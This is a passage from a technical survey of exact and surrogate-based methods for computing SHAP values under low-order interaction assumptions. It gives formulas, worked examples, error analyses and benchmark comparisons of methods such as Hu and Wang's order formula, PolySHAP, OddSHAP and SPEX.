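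|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average marginal contribution | 1 | 7/4 | 17/6 | 17/4 | 6 |

Each step is 1/3 larger than the one before, so the averages lie on a quadratic, as they should for order 3.

Hu and Wang use the smallest and largest sizes, which have the fewest coalitions. For $K\ge3$, their formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{m=0}^{q}a_m\bigl(\bar\Delta_m+\bar\Delta_{p-1-m}\bigr),\qquad q=\left\lfloor\frac{K-1}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

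and the weights $a_m$ come from a system with one equation for each $r$ from 0 to $q$:

$$2\sum_{m=r}^{q}h_{r,m}\,a_m=\frac{(r!)^2}{(2r+1)!},\qquad\text{where}\quad h_{r,m}=\binom{p-1-2r}{m-r}\Big/\binom{p-1}{m}.$$

The equation for $r$ concerns a component that contains $i$ and $2r$ other features. The right side is the Shapley weight of a coalition with a given half of those other features. The factor $h_{r,m}$ is the proportion of size-$m$ coalitions that contain this half and lack the other half. A coalition with fewer than $r$ features can't contain the given half, so the last equation involves only $a_q$. We solve that equation first and work backwards. Hu and Wang prove by induction that weights satisfying these equations are correct for every component of up to $K$ features.

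For $K=3$ or 4, the equations are $2a_1/(p-1)=1/6$ and $2(a_0+a_1)=1$, so

$$a_1=\frac{p-1}{12},\qquad a_0=\frac{7-p}{12}.$$

With five features, $a_1=1/3$ and $a_0=1/6$. Feature 3 receives

$$\tfrac16(1+6)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac74+\tfrac{17}{4}\right)=\tfrac{19}{6},$$

the same value as before, without using coalitions from the middle column of the table.

Hu and Wang give the cost for order 3 or 4 as $2p$ function evaluations. This is the number of marginal contributions for one feature, each of which is a difference between two coalition values. A single feature requires $4p$ coalition values, or 80 when $p=20$. Explaining 20 features separately would take 1,600 evaluations, but the features share many coalitions, and 422 are enough for all of them. In general, we need every coalition with at most $q+1$ features present or at most $q+1$ missing:

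| Order | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 42 | 62 |
| 3 or 4 | 112 | 422 | 932 |
| 5 or 6 | 352 | 2,702 | 9,052 |
| 7 or 8 | 772 | 12,392 | 63,862 |
| Direct computation | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |

Each of these evaluations runs the whole model, so evaluating the components separately usually takes less work when they are available. A thirty-feature model with every component up to order 4 has 31,930 components, so 932 evaluations would compute about 30 million component values, compared with 472,760 for the component method.

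### Why orders three and four share a formula

Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$c_{\text{odd}}(S)=\tfrac12\bigl[c(S)-c(N\setminus S)\bigr],\qquad c_{\text{even}}(S)=\tfrac12\bigl[c(S)+c(N\setminus S)\bigr].$$

Swapping the present and removed features reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part.

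We can see why by pairing each order of the features with its reverse. Suppose feature $i$ joins the coalition $P$ in one order. In the reverse order, it joins the coalition of all features outside $P\cup\{i\}$. For an even value function, the value in the reverse order is $c(P\cup\{i\})$ before $i$ joins and $c(P)$ after, so the two marginal contributions cancel.

The component $x_3x_4x_5$ shows what this does to interactions. Write each feature as the midpoint between its input and reference values plus a deviation $y$. The midpoints are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, which gives

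$$x_3x_4x_5=4.5+3y_3+2.25y_4+3y_5+1.5y_3y_4+2y_3y_5+1.5y_4y_5+y_3y_4y_5.$$

Swapping present and removed features reverses the sign of every deviation. Products of two deviations stay the same, so they belong to the even part and contribute nothing to the SHAP values. Feature 3's deviation changes from −0.5 to 0.5, so the term $3y_3$ contributes 3 to its SHAP value. The last term changes from −0.25 to 0.25, and by symmetry each of its three features gets a third of that change, or 1/6. The total for feature 3 is again 19/6.

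Raising a model's order from 3 to 4 adds only products of four deviations, which are even. Hu and Wang's formula for $K\ge3$ pairs small coalitions with large ones, so the even part cancels. A formula that is exact for order 3 is therefore also exact for order 4, and the same holds for orders 5 and 6. The formula for $K=1$ uses a single unpaired marginal contribution, which takes less computation but includes the even part, so it is not exact for order 2.

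Quadrature has the same pattern. In Wettenstein and colleagues' method for trees, a path with three or four features needs two points for exact values, and a path with five or six needs three. At those points, however, the integrand is an average over coalitions of every size, which is easy to compute for a product but takes much more computation for a black box.

The odd part also explains why sampling each coalition together with its complement, a common refinement of KernelSHAP, reduces the error. Practitioners had seen the reduction but did not know the reason. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that the paired linear regression gives the same SHAP values as a regression that also includes every two-feature interaction, if the sample is large enough to fit both. *PolySHAP* also reports the same match between orders 3 and 4 in experiments, and conjectures that it holds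 for every odd order and the next even one.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves the conjecture. With paired coalitions, the regression splits into separate fits for the odd and even parts. Raising the order from an odd number to the next even one changes only the even fit, which does not affect the SHAP values.

### Interactions above the assumed order

Assuming too high an order adds computing time but no error, whereas assuming too low an order can cause large errors because the weights grow with the number of features $p$ and differ in sign. For order 4, $a_0\approx-1.08$ and $a_1\approx1.58$ when $p=20$, and the same weights are −7.75 and 8.25 when $p=100$. In effect, the formula infers the values of mid-sized coalitions from those of the smallest and largest ones.

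Hu and Wang do not analyze this risk, but we can work it out from their weights. A dividend that belongs to $k$ features should give each of them a share of $1/k$. For $k\ge3$, the order-4 formula gives each feature $(7-k)/12$ instead. This is correct for $k=3$ and $k=4$ and wrong for every larger $k$. The table shows each feature's share of a dividend of 1, using the version of the order-2 formula that starts from the empty coalition:

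| Features in the interaction | Exact | Order-2 formula | Order-4 formula | Order-6 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −1.08 | 1.45 |

The error depends on how many features interact, not on the total number in the model, so a weak interaction among 20 features can cause a larger error than a stronger one among five. Moving to a higher-order formula can also increase the error before still higher orders reduce it, as the last row shows.

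Comparing the sum of the SHAP values with $f(x)-f(z)$ can reveal that the assumed order is too low. For example, if a five-feature interaction has a dividend of 1, the order-4 formula distributes only 5/6 of it. The sum can still be right if errors from several interactions cancel.

Large weights also magnify errors in the coalition values. If each value has an independent error with standard deviation $s$, the order-4 formula gives SHAP values with a standard deviation of about $2.3s$ for 20 features and $15.6s$ for 100. Such errors arise when marginal SHAP draws a new background sample for every coalition. Using the same rows for every coalition avoids them, because the coalition values are then exact for that sample.

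*Fast approximation of Shapley values through fractional factorial designs* (2025) treats each feature's presence or absence as a factor in a designed experiment. Under certain conditions, its method gives exact values for $p$ features from fewer than $4p^2-4$ coalitions, which is 1,596 for 20 features. Fumagalli and colleagues, who tested the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, say its main assumption is that no interaction involves five or more features. Whether this limit of order 4 is realistic depends on the model.

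On two boosted-tree models, the method's mean squared error was about 170 and 2,900 times smaller than that of permutation sampling, but on a language model and an image model it was 2.6 and 4.4 times larger. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions of order 5 and above were largely negligible in the tree models but substantial in the neural networks. They did not test Hu and Wang's formula, but its order-4 version also relies on these interactions being negligible. We would therefore need evidence that a deep network's interactions are low-order before applying the formula to it.

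### When the order is unknown

If the order is unknown, Hu and Wang suggest computing SHAP values with the formula for order 1, then with those for orders 2, 4, 6 and so on. The procedure skips odd orders after 1 because each would give the same values as the next even order. After each step, it divides the mean squared change in the SHAP values by their variance and stops when the result falls below a threshold.

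Their simulation used a threshold of 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical change of 1% of a standard deviation, and a maximum order of 10. If the model's true order is 6, the values for orders 6 and 8 are identical, so the procedure stops by order 8.

The table gives the times for the simulated models described earlier, with the average of the data as the reference point. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the six-feature interaction.

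| Method | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Order formula, order 2 | 0.034 s | 0.078 s |
| Order formula, order 4 | 0.17 s | 0.84 s |
| Order formula, order 6, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.63 s | 5.62 s |
| Iterative, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.59 s | 5.41 s |
| Iterative, $\alpha=1$ | 1.33 s | 26.8 s |
| Iterative, $\alpha=2$ | 1.24 s | 25.28 s |

The running time was nearly proportional to the number of coalitions. With 20 features, order 6 needs 6.4 times as many coalitions as order 4 and took 6.7 times as long. At order 6, the formula gave exact values in about the same time as Captum's permutation sampling with 100 samples, which took 5.01 seconds.

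With $\alpha=0.5$, the iterative procedure stopped at order 6 because the values had hardly changed since order 4. With the stronger interactions, it continued to order 8, which only confirmed that the order-6 values were already right. For 20 features, this last step took nearly four fifths of the running time.

The required order also depends on the reference point. When Hu and Wang used the 97.5th percentile of each feature instead of the average, even the model with $\alpha=0.5$ required order 8. The six-feature product changes more between a typical input and this distant reference point, so the order-4 values were less accurate.

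The simulation always ended with exact values, but the stopping rule does not guarantee this. It compares two approximations, and both can be wrong in the same way. Suppose a model includes a term that equals 1 when at least two of three yes-or-no features are "yes", and 0 otherwise. All three features are "no" at the reference point and "yes" in the input. Adding one of them to the empty coalition leaves the term at 0, and adding it when all the others are present leaves the term at 1. The formulas for orders 1 and 2, starting from the empty coalition, therefore both give the three features nothing from this term, although each should receive 1/3. If all three features are "yes" in every input being explained and the rest of the model has only main effects, the procedure stops at order 2. Checking the sum of the SHAP values would reveal the error, because the sum would be too small by 1.

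Averaging over many inputs can also hide a large change for one of them. With 10,000 inputs, a feature's SHAP value could change by 0.9 standard deviations for one input and stay the same for the others, and the criterion would be 0.000081, below the threshold. If that input described a loan applicant, a lender explaining a refusal to them would want to know about the change.

Hu and Wang note the opposite case, in which a few inputs or features keep the procedure running after the rest have converged. They suggest dropping the converged ones and continuing with the others. Applying the stopping rule to each input separately would allow this and also prevent the averaging problem.

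### Feature orders and separate blocks

We can also let $S$ be the features that precede $i$ in some order, so that $S'$ contains the features that precede $i$ in the reverse order. One pass through the features and back therefore gives exact values for a model of order 2, as Mayer and Wüthrich proved. This takes $2p$ evaluations, two fewer than starting from the empty coalition.

With higher-order interactions, one pair of orders no longer gives exact values, but the errors are limited. In the five-feature example, adding the features in numerical order and then in reverse gives features 3, 4 and 5 the values 3.5, 4 and 3.5. The exact values are 19/6, 14/3 and 19/6. The middle feature gets 2/3 too little and the other two get 1/3 too much each, so the total of 11 is still correct. Averaging over three such pairs, with each of the three features in the middle once, gives the exact values.

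The correct total is an example of a general property that Mayer and Wüthrich prove. If the features fall into blocks with no interactions between blocks, any single ordering of the features, even without its reverse, gives each block its correct total. A block's value changes only when one of its own features is added, and these changes sum to the difference between having none of the block and having all of it, whichever other features are added in between.

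They demonstrate this with a game of five players. Players 1 and 2 have at most a pairwise interaction, players 3, 4 and 5 interact in a more complicated way, and the two blocks do not affect each other. One order and its reverse gave:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Total of 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.1116 | 0.5998 | 0.7837 | 0.2719 |
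| One order and its reverse | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.5522 | 1.4810 | 0.3431 | 0.2719 |

The first two values are exact. The values in the second block are poor, with player 4 receiving more than twice the correct amount, but their total is right. A user who checked only the totals would not notice the errors.

KernelSHAP lacks this property, even with paired sampling. With 100 random coalitions and their complements, it gave player 1 a value of −0.8593 instead of −0.8153. The game has only 32 coalitions, so evaluating each once would have given the exact answer with less work. In a second game, with nine players in three blocks, one ordering of the players and its reverse gave the correct totals for all three blocks, while KernelSHAP gave the third block −0.9400 instead of −0.7954.

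Paired KernelSHAP is exact if the whole game has order 2. Mayer and Wüthrich show that any $p-1$ linearly independent coalitions and their complements, along with the full and empty coalitions, are then enough to compute the exact SHAP values. If different choices of coalitions lead to different SHAP values, the order must be higher than 2.

For games of higher order, neither method is better in every respect. In a test with ten players, a pair of orders gave smaller errors than a pair of coalitions, but it required 20 evaluations instead of two. After adjusting for the number of evaluations, Mayer and Wüthrich found KernelSHAP more efficient. They still favor using orders because the results can reveal which features interact. If a group of features receives the same total in every order, it probably forms a separate block. In their nine-player game, the attributions of players in different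 blocks had zero covariance across random orders, so the covariance matrix showed all three blocks. With a limited number of orders, the estimated covariances will not be exactly zero, so the user has to decide which are small enough to ignore.

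## Fitting a low-order decomposition to a black-box model

The exact methods described so far need a list of components, a formula for the model or a reliable limit on its order. When none of these is available, we can fit a simpler function, called a surrogate, to the model's outputs and compute the surrogate's SHAP values exactly. These values only approximate the model's SHAP values, and their accuracy depends on how well the surrogate fits the model.

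A surrogate can approximate either the model or the value function. A model surrogate takes the features as inputs, and we fit it once and reuse it for every prediction. A value-function surrogate estimates the coalition value $c(S)$ for a single prediction from which features are present, so each new prediction needs a new fit. The model surrogate needs less computation when there are many predictions to explain, but it has to match the model over the whole range of inputs, while the value-function surrogate has only $2^p$ values to match. The value-function surrogate also works with any removal rule, including conditional SHAP, because we fit it to the coalition values however they are computed.

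### From errors in the fit to errors in the SHAP values

Let $\hat c(S)$ be the surrogate's coalition values, and suppose they are within $\varepsilon$ of $c(S)$ for every coalition. A marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, so the surrogate's version is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. A SHAP value is a weighted average of marginal contributions with weights that sum to 1, so

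$$|\phi_i(\hat c)-\phi_i(c)|\le 2\varepsilon.$$

In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) prove this bound and a similar one for interactions. The error reaches $2\varepsilon$ if the surrogate is too high by $\varepsilon$ whenever feature $i$ is present and too low by $\varepsilon$ whenever it is absent.

The same reasoning applies to rankings. The difference between two features' SHAP values is an average of $c(S\cup\{i\})-c(S\cup\{j\})$ over coalitions $S$ that contain neither feature, so it too is off by at most $2\varepsilon$. In the loan example, the SHAP values were 1.928 for credit age and 1.010 for recent inquiries. A surrogate would keep them in this order if its log-odds were within 0.45 of the model's for all 1,024 coalitions.

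A good average fit on the data does not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$, because baseline and marginal SHAP evaluate the model at mixtures of the input and reference values, which may lie far from any real row. Two models can agree on every row and still have different SHAP values, as in the earlier example of $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$.

Testing the surrogate on random coalitions helps, but an average over coalitions can also mislead. Suppose a surrogate for 30 features is exact except at the empty coalition, where it is off by 1. Only one coalition in about a billion is wrong, so the error hardly affects $R^2$, the share of the variance that the surrogate reproduces. But the empty coalition has a weight of 1/30 in every SHAP value, so all 30 values are off by 1/30 and their sum is off by 1. Many methods prevent this error by forcing the surrogate to match the empty and full coalitions, but the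 problem remains for other small and large coalitions. About 96% of the coalitions of 30 features have between 10 and 20 members, but marginal contributions between coalitions of these sizes get only a third of the Shapley weight.

### Surrogates for the whole model

Gevaert and Saeys (2022), in *PDD-SHAP*, fit the components of a decomposition directly. For each set of up to $k$ features, their algorithm averages the model's output over the remaining features, subtracts the components already fitted to smaller sets, and trains a regression tree on what is left. It then splits each component equally among its features. Because the algorithm averages over whole background rows, the components it estimates are the dividends of marginal SHAP even when the features are dependent, although Gevaert and Saeys say the approach assumes independent features.

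The method was tested on gradient-boosted models for five tabular datasets, with 100 background rows. With $k=2$, the $R^2$ between its SHAP values and those from a sampling method was close to 0.9 or higher on most datasets. An $R^2$ of 0.9 means a typical error of about a third of the SHAP values' standard deviation, though some of that error may come from the sampling method.

For housing data with 10 features, training the surrogate took 1.64 seconds and using it to explain 1,000 predictions took 0.01 seconds. The fastest alternative took 68 seconds to explain 1,000 predictions. For a superconductor dataset with 82 features, training took 120 seconds, while the fastest alternative explained 1,000 predictions in 97 seconds, so the surrogate would save time on this dataset only after about 1,200 predictions.

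Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, use a different set of building blocks. Their method, FourierSHAP, requires yes-or-no features, so continuous ones must first go into bins. The building block for a set $T$ of features is

$$\chi_T(x)=(-1)^{\text{number of features in }T\text{ equal to 1}}.$$

Any function of yes-or-no features is a weighted sum of such terms, and a function of order $K$ needs only terms with at most $K$ features. A tree ensemble has an exact representation of this kind. For a black box, the method estimates the largest terms from the model's outputs.

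Suppose the input $x$ and the reference point $z$ differ on $a$ of the features in $T$. Switching any of these features from its value in $z$ to its value in $x$ reverses the term's sign, so the successive changes are $-2\chi_T(z)$, $+2\chi_T(z)$, $-2\chi_T(z)$ and so on. SHAP averages over all switching orders, so each of the $a$ features is equally likely to be in each position. If $a$ is even, the changes cancel and every feature's SHAP value for the term is zero. If $a$ is odd, the changes sum to $-2\chi_T(z)$, and each of the $a$ features has a SHAP value of $-2\chi_T(z)/a$. SHAP values are additive, so we multiply each term's values by its weight and add them up.

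Gorji and colleagues rely on evidence that fully connected networks with binary inputs tend to learn functions with few, low-order terms. For a network without this tendency, the decomposition would need more terms or be less accurate.

### Surrogates for one prediction

Ordinary regression on sampled coalitions can fit a low-order decomposition to a value function. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) fits a surrogate with no interactions above order $k$. For 14 features, the surrogate has 105 coefficients when $k=2$ and 469 when $k=3$, compared with 16,384 coalitions. In tests with 9 to 14 features, surrogates of order 1 and 2 were too inflexible, and their errors shrank slowly. Order 3 was usually the best choice because order 4 needed more evaluations before it became useful. On two datasets, KernelSHAP was more accurate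 until the number of evaluations was large enough.

They suggest choosing $k$ for a new model by raising it until the fit stops improving much. The same sampled coalitions can be used for every $k$, so this needs no extra model evaluations.

PolySHAP lets the user choose which interactions to include. Its surrogate has a coefficient $\beta_i$ for each feature and a coefficient $\beta_T$ for each chosen interaction, which counts only when all the features in $T$ are present. These coefficients are the surrogate's dividends, so its SHAP values are

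$$\phi_i=\beta_i+\sum_{T:\,i\in T}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

The regression weights a coalition of size $s$ by $1/\bigl[s(p-s)\binom ps\bigr]$ and forces the surrogate to match the empty and full coalitions. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli et al.) proves that with these weights, the estimates converge to the exact SHAP values as the sample grows to include every coalition, even if the model has interactions that the surrogate omits.

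The proof starts from a 1988 result by Charnes and colleagues that, for any value function, the best fit without interactions has the SHAP values as its coefficients. Least squares finds the allowed function closest to the original. The set of all value functions is like a room, the functions PolySHAP can fit are its floor, and the functions without interactions are a line on the floor. Dropping from a point in the room straight down to the floor and then moving to the nearest point on the line leads to the same place as taking the shortest path from the original point to the line. The original value function and its best PolySHAP fit therefore have the same best fit without interactions, and so the same SHAP values.

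A surrogate can fit poorly and still give the correct SHAP values. In a small example, three features together have value 1, and every smaller coalition has value 0. We fit a surrogate whose only interaction is between features 1 and 2. The best coefficients are −1/6 for each of features 1 and 2, 1/3 for feature 3 and 1 for the interaction. This surrogate is wrong for all six coalitions of one or two features. For example, it gives the pair $\{1,2\}$ a value of 2/3 instead of 0. But it gives all three features the correct SHAP value of 1/3, which for features 1 and 2 is $-\tfrac16+\tfrac12$. PDD-SHAP with $k=2$ would give every feature zero, because it leaves out the three-feature component without refitting the others.

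Convergence alone is of little use, because anyone who has evaluated every coalition can compute the SHAP values directly. With fewer evaluations, the surrogate helps by modelling interactions that would otherwise act as noise in the regression. As the previous section explained, sampling coalitions in complementary pairs already accounts for two-feature interactions, so adding interaction terms helps only from order 3. Including all order-3 terms gave the lowest errors on several datasets with up to 30 features. With 101 features, however, a full order-3 surrogate has 171,801 coefficients, far more than the tests' limit of 20,000 evaluations.

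OddSHAP selects the interactions automatically. It fits boosted trees to the sampled coalition values and extracts the trees' largest Fourier terms that have an odd number of features, since only odd terms affect SHAP values. It then repeats the weighted regression with only the extracted terms. By default it uses about one term for every ten evaluations. With 10,000 evaluations, Fumagalli and colleagues found that adding roughly 1,000 terms reduced the mean squared error by a factor of at least 6, and of 62 on a cancer dataset. Adding many more terms made the errors grow again because there was too little data to fit each one.

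### Correcting a biased surrogate

We can also use boosted trees as the surrogate, since TreeSHAP computes their SHAP values quickly. However, an ordinary tree fit lacks PolySHAP's guarantee. If the trees cannot represent the value function, their SHAP values can stay wrong no matter how many coalitions we evaluate, an error called misspecification bias.

RegressionMSR, the method of *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), removes the bias by also estimating the SHAP values of the surrogate's errors. Shapley's linearity axiom gives

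$$\phi_i(c)=\phi_i(\hat c)+\phi_i(c-\hat c).$$

TreeSHAP computes the first term exactly, and sampling estimates the second. A good surrogate leaves small errors, which sampling can estimate precisely. The trees may overfit their training coalitions, so it is safer to measure the errors on other coalitions. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), which applies the same correction to a variant of the Shapley value, uses at most 20% of the evaluations to fit the surrogate and the rest to correct it.

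Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods on eight value functions, with about 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives mean squared errors for five of the functions and the average rank over all eight. Errors are comparable only within a column because the models' outputs have different scales. LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP with improved sampling.

| Method | Language, 14 features (×10⁻⁵) | Image, 16 features (×10⁻⁵) | Cancer, 30 features (×10⁻⁵) | Health survey, 79 features (×10⁻⁵) | Crime, 101 features | Average rank |
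|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.8 | 0.13 | 1.50 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 | 24 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 62 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Boosted trees, uncorrected | 36 | 4.6 | 42 | 70 | 5.3 | 5.00 |
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 11 | 350 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| FourierSHAP | 1,900 | 490 | 7,700 | 17,000 | 190 | 9.12 |

The correction reduced the trees' error by a factor of about 12 for the language model and 9 for the crime data, but only 1.4 for the cancer data. OddSHAP was the most accurate on the three tabular datasets shown, and RegressionMSR was slightly better on the two neural networks. FourierSHAP came last in this test, which gave it a fixed number of evaluations for each prediction. It is intended to reuse one fit for many predictions, so its ranking here is weak evidence of how well it performs in that setting.

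Measuring the surrogates' errors requires exact SHAP values, so every model in the benchmark had them. The tabular models were boosted trees, which have fast exact algorithms. For the 14-feature language task, evaluating every coalition takes only 11 times as many evaluations as the surrogates used. Surrogates are most useful for large neural networks with many features, where nobody can check the errors against exact values.

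Most of these methods decide how to sample before they observe any coalition values. *ShaplEIG* (2026) and *ShapleyOG* (2026) instead use Gaussian processes as surrogates and choose new coalitions based on the values already observed.

### Tensor networks for graphs

TN-SHAP-G builds its surrogate on the input graph, such as a molecule. Each node gets a small table of numbers, with one part for when the node is present and another for when it is absent. Neighbouring tables share an index that takes $\chi$ values. To obtain a coalition's value, the algorithm multiplies the matching entries and sums over all the shared indices. If a single edge joins two halves $A$ and $B$ of the graph, the surrogate has the form

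$$\hat c(S)=\sum_{\alpha=1}^{\chi}g_\alpha(S\cap A)\,h_\alpha(S\cap B).$$

The number $\chi$ therefore limits how complicated the interaction between the two halves can be, but not how many nodes take part in it. With $\chi=1$, the surrogate can be a product over every node. Its SHAP values follow from an integral like the one for products of one-feature functions.

On molecules with up to 20 atoms, the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's SHAP values and the exact ones was above 0.99. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so it would be 1 even if every surrogate value were double the exact one. Heidari and Rabusseau also found that surrogates with a higher $R^2$ on unseen coalitions tended to have more accurate SHAP values. This makes $R^2$ a useful check, although it does not give the $\varepsilon$ in the error bound.

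For a graph network with a linear readout, GraphSHAP-IQ, the exact method described earlier, is usually the better choice. On 20 small molecules, GraphSHAP-IQ took 11.6 seconds for one request, while TN-SHAP-G took 197.8 seconds, mostly for training. TN-SHAP-G was faster on most of the molecules only when there were 50 requests about the same molecule, and GraphSHAP-IQ could avoid repeating work across those requests by storing its dividends. TN-SHAP-G's surrogate has a clearer advantage when the model is a black box.

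### How low-order real models are

The evidence for low order is strongest for tabular models. PDD-SHAP's results suggest that main effects and pairwise interactions account for most of the SHAP values on most of its datasets, though accuracy on Abalone kept improving at higher orders. As noted in the previous section, Fumagalli and colleagues found negligible high-order interactions in boosted trees but substantial ones in language and image models. They based this on Fourier terms estimated from 100,000 evaluations of each value function.

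A language model's input can contain thousands of words, so even the two-word interactions are too many to fit one by one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few interactions matter. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods without interactions credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, while SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction.

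SPEX masks words in patterns borrowed from error-correcting codes. The patterns sort the Fourier terms into groups, and if few terms are large, many groups contain only one large term. Shifting the masks changes that term's sign in a sequence that reveals which words it involves. The method handles about 1,000 inputs and reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods without interactions. Most of the interactions it found involved fewer than five words, but its settings limit it to interactions of roughly five words, so this result cannot rule out larger ones. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that SPEX has been tested on only a few datasets.

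With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut this tenfold by using a second regularity. When a group of words had one of the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word were also among the strongest, on average. Boosted trees suit this pattern because they build up interactions one split at a time. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and keeps the trees' largest Fourier terms. About 200 terms were enough to match the trees' accuracy on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

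The 80% figure comes from 20 examples of each task, after SPEX had reached an $R^2$ above 0.9, so it is weaker evidence about cases that a sparse surrogate fits less well. The language models in these studies were also small by 2026 standards, with at most 8 billion parameters in the main experiments.

Sparse and low-order are different properties. A model with a single interaction among 20 words is sparse but has order 20, and an order-4 formula would give badly wrong SHAP values for it. For language models, the evidence supports searching for a few important interactions more than it supports assuming a maximum order.

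These studies also measure success differently from SHAP, by testing how well a surrogate predicts the output when about half of the words, chosen at random, are masked. Butler and colleagues report that a surrogate without interactions that uses SHAP values as its coefficients can have an $R^2$ below zero on this test, which is worse than always predicting the average. Correct SHAP values can do this badly because Shapley's rule gives much more weight to coalitions with very few or nearly all of the words.

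For tabular data, a lender can avoid the approximation by using the low-order surrogate to make decisions, provided it predicts new outcomes as well as the original model. The surrogate's SHAP values are then exact for the model in use.
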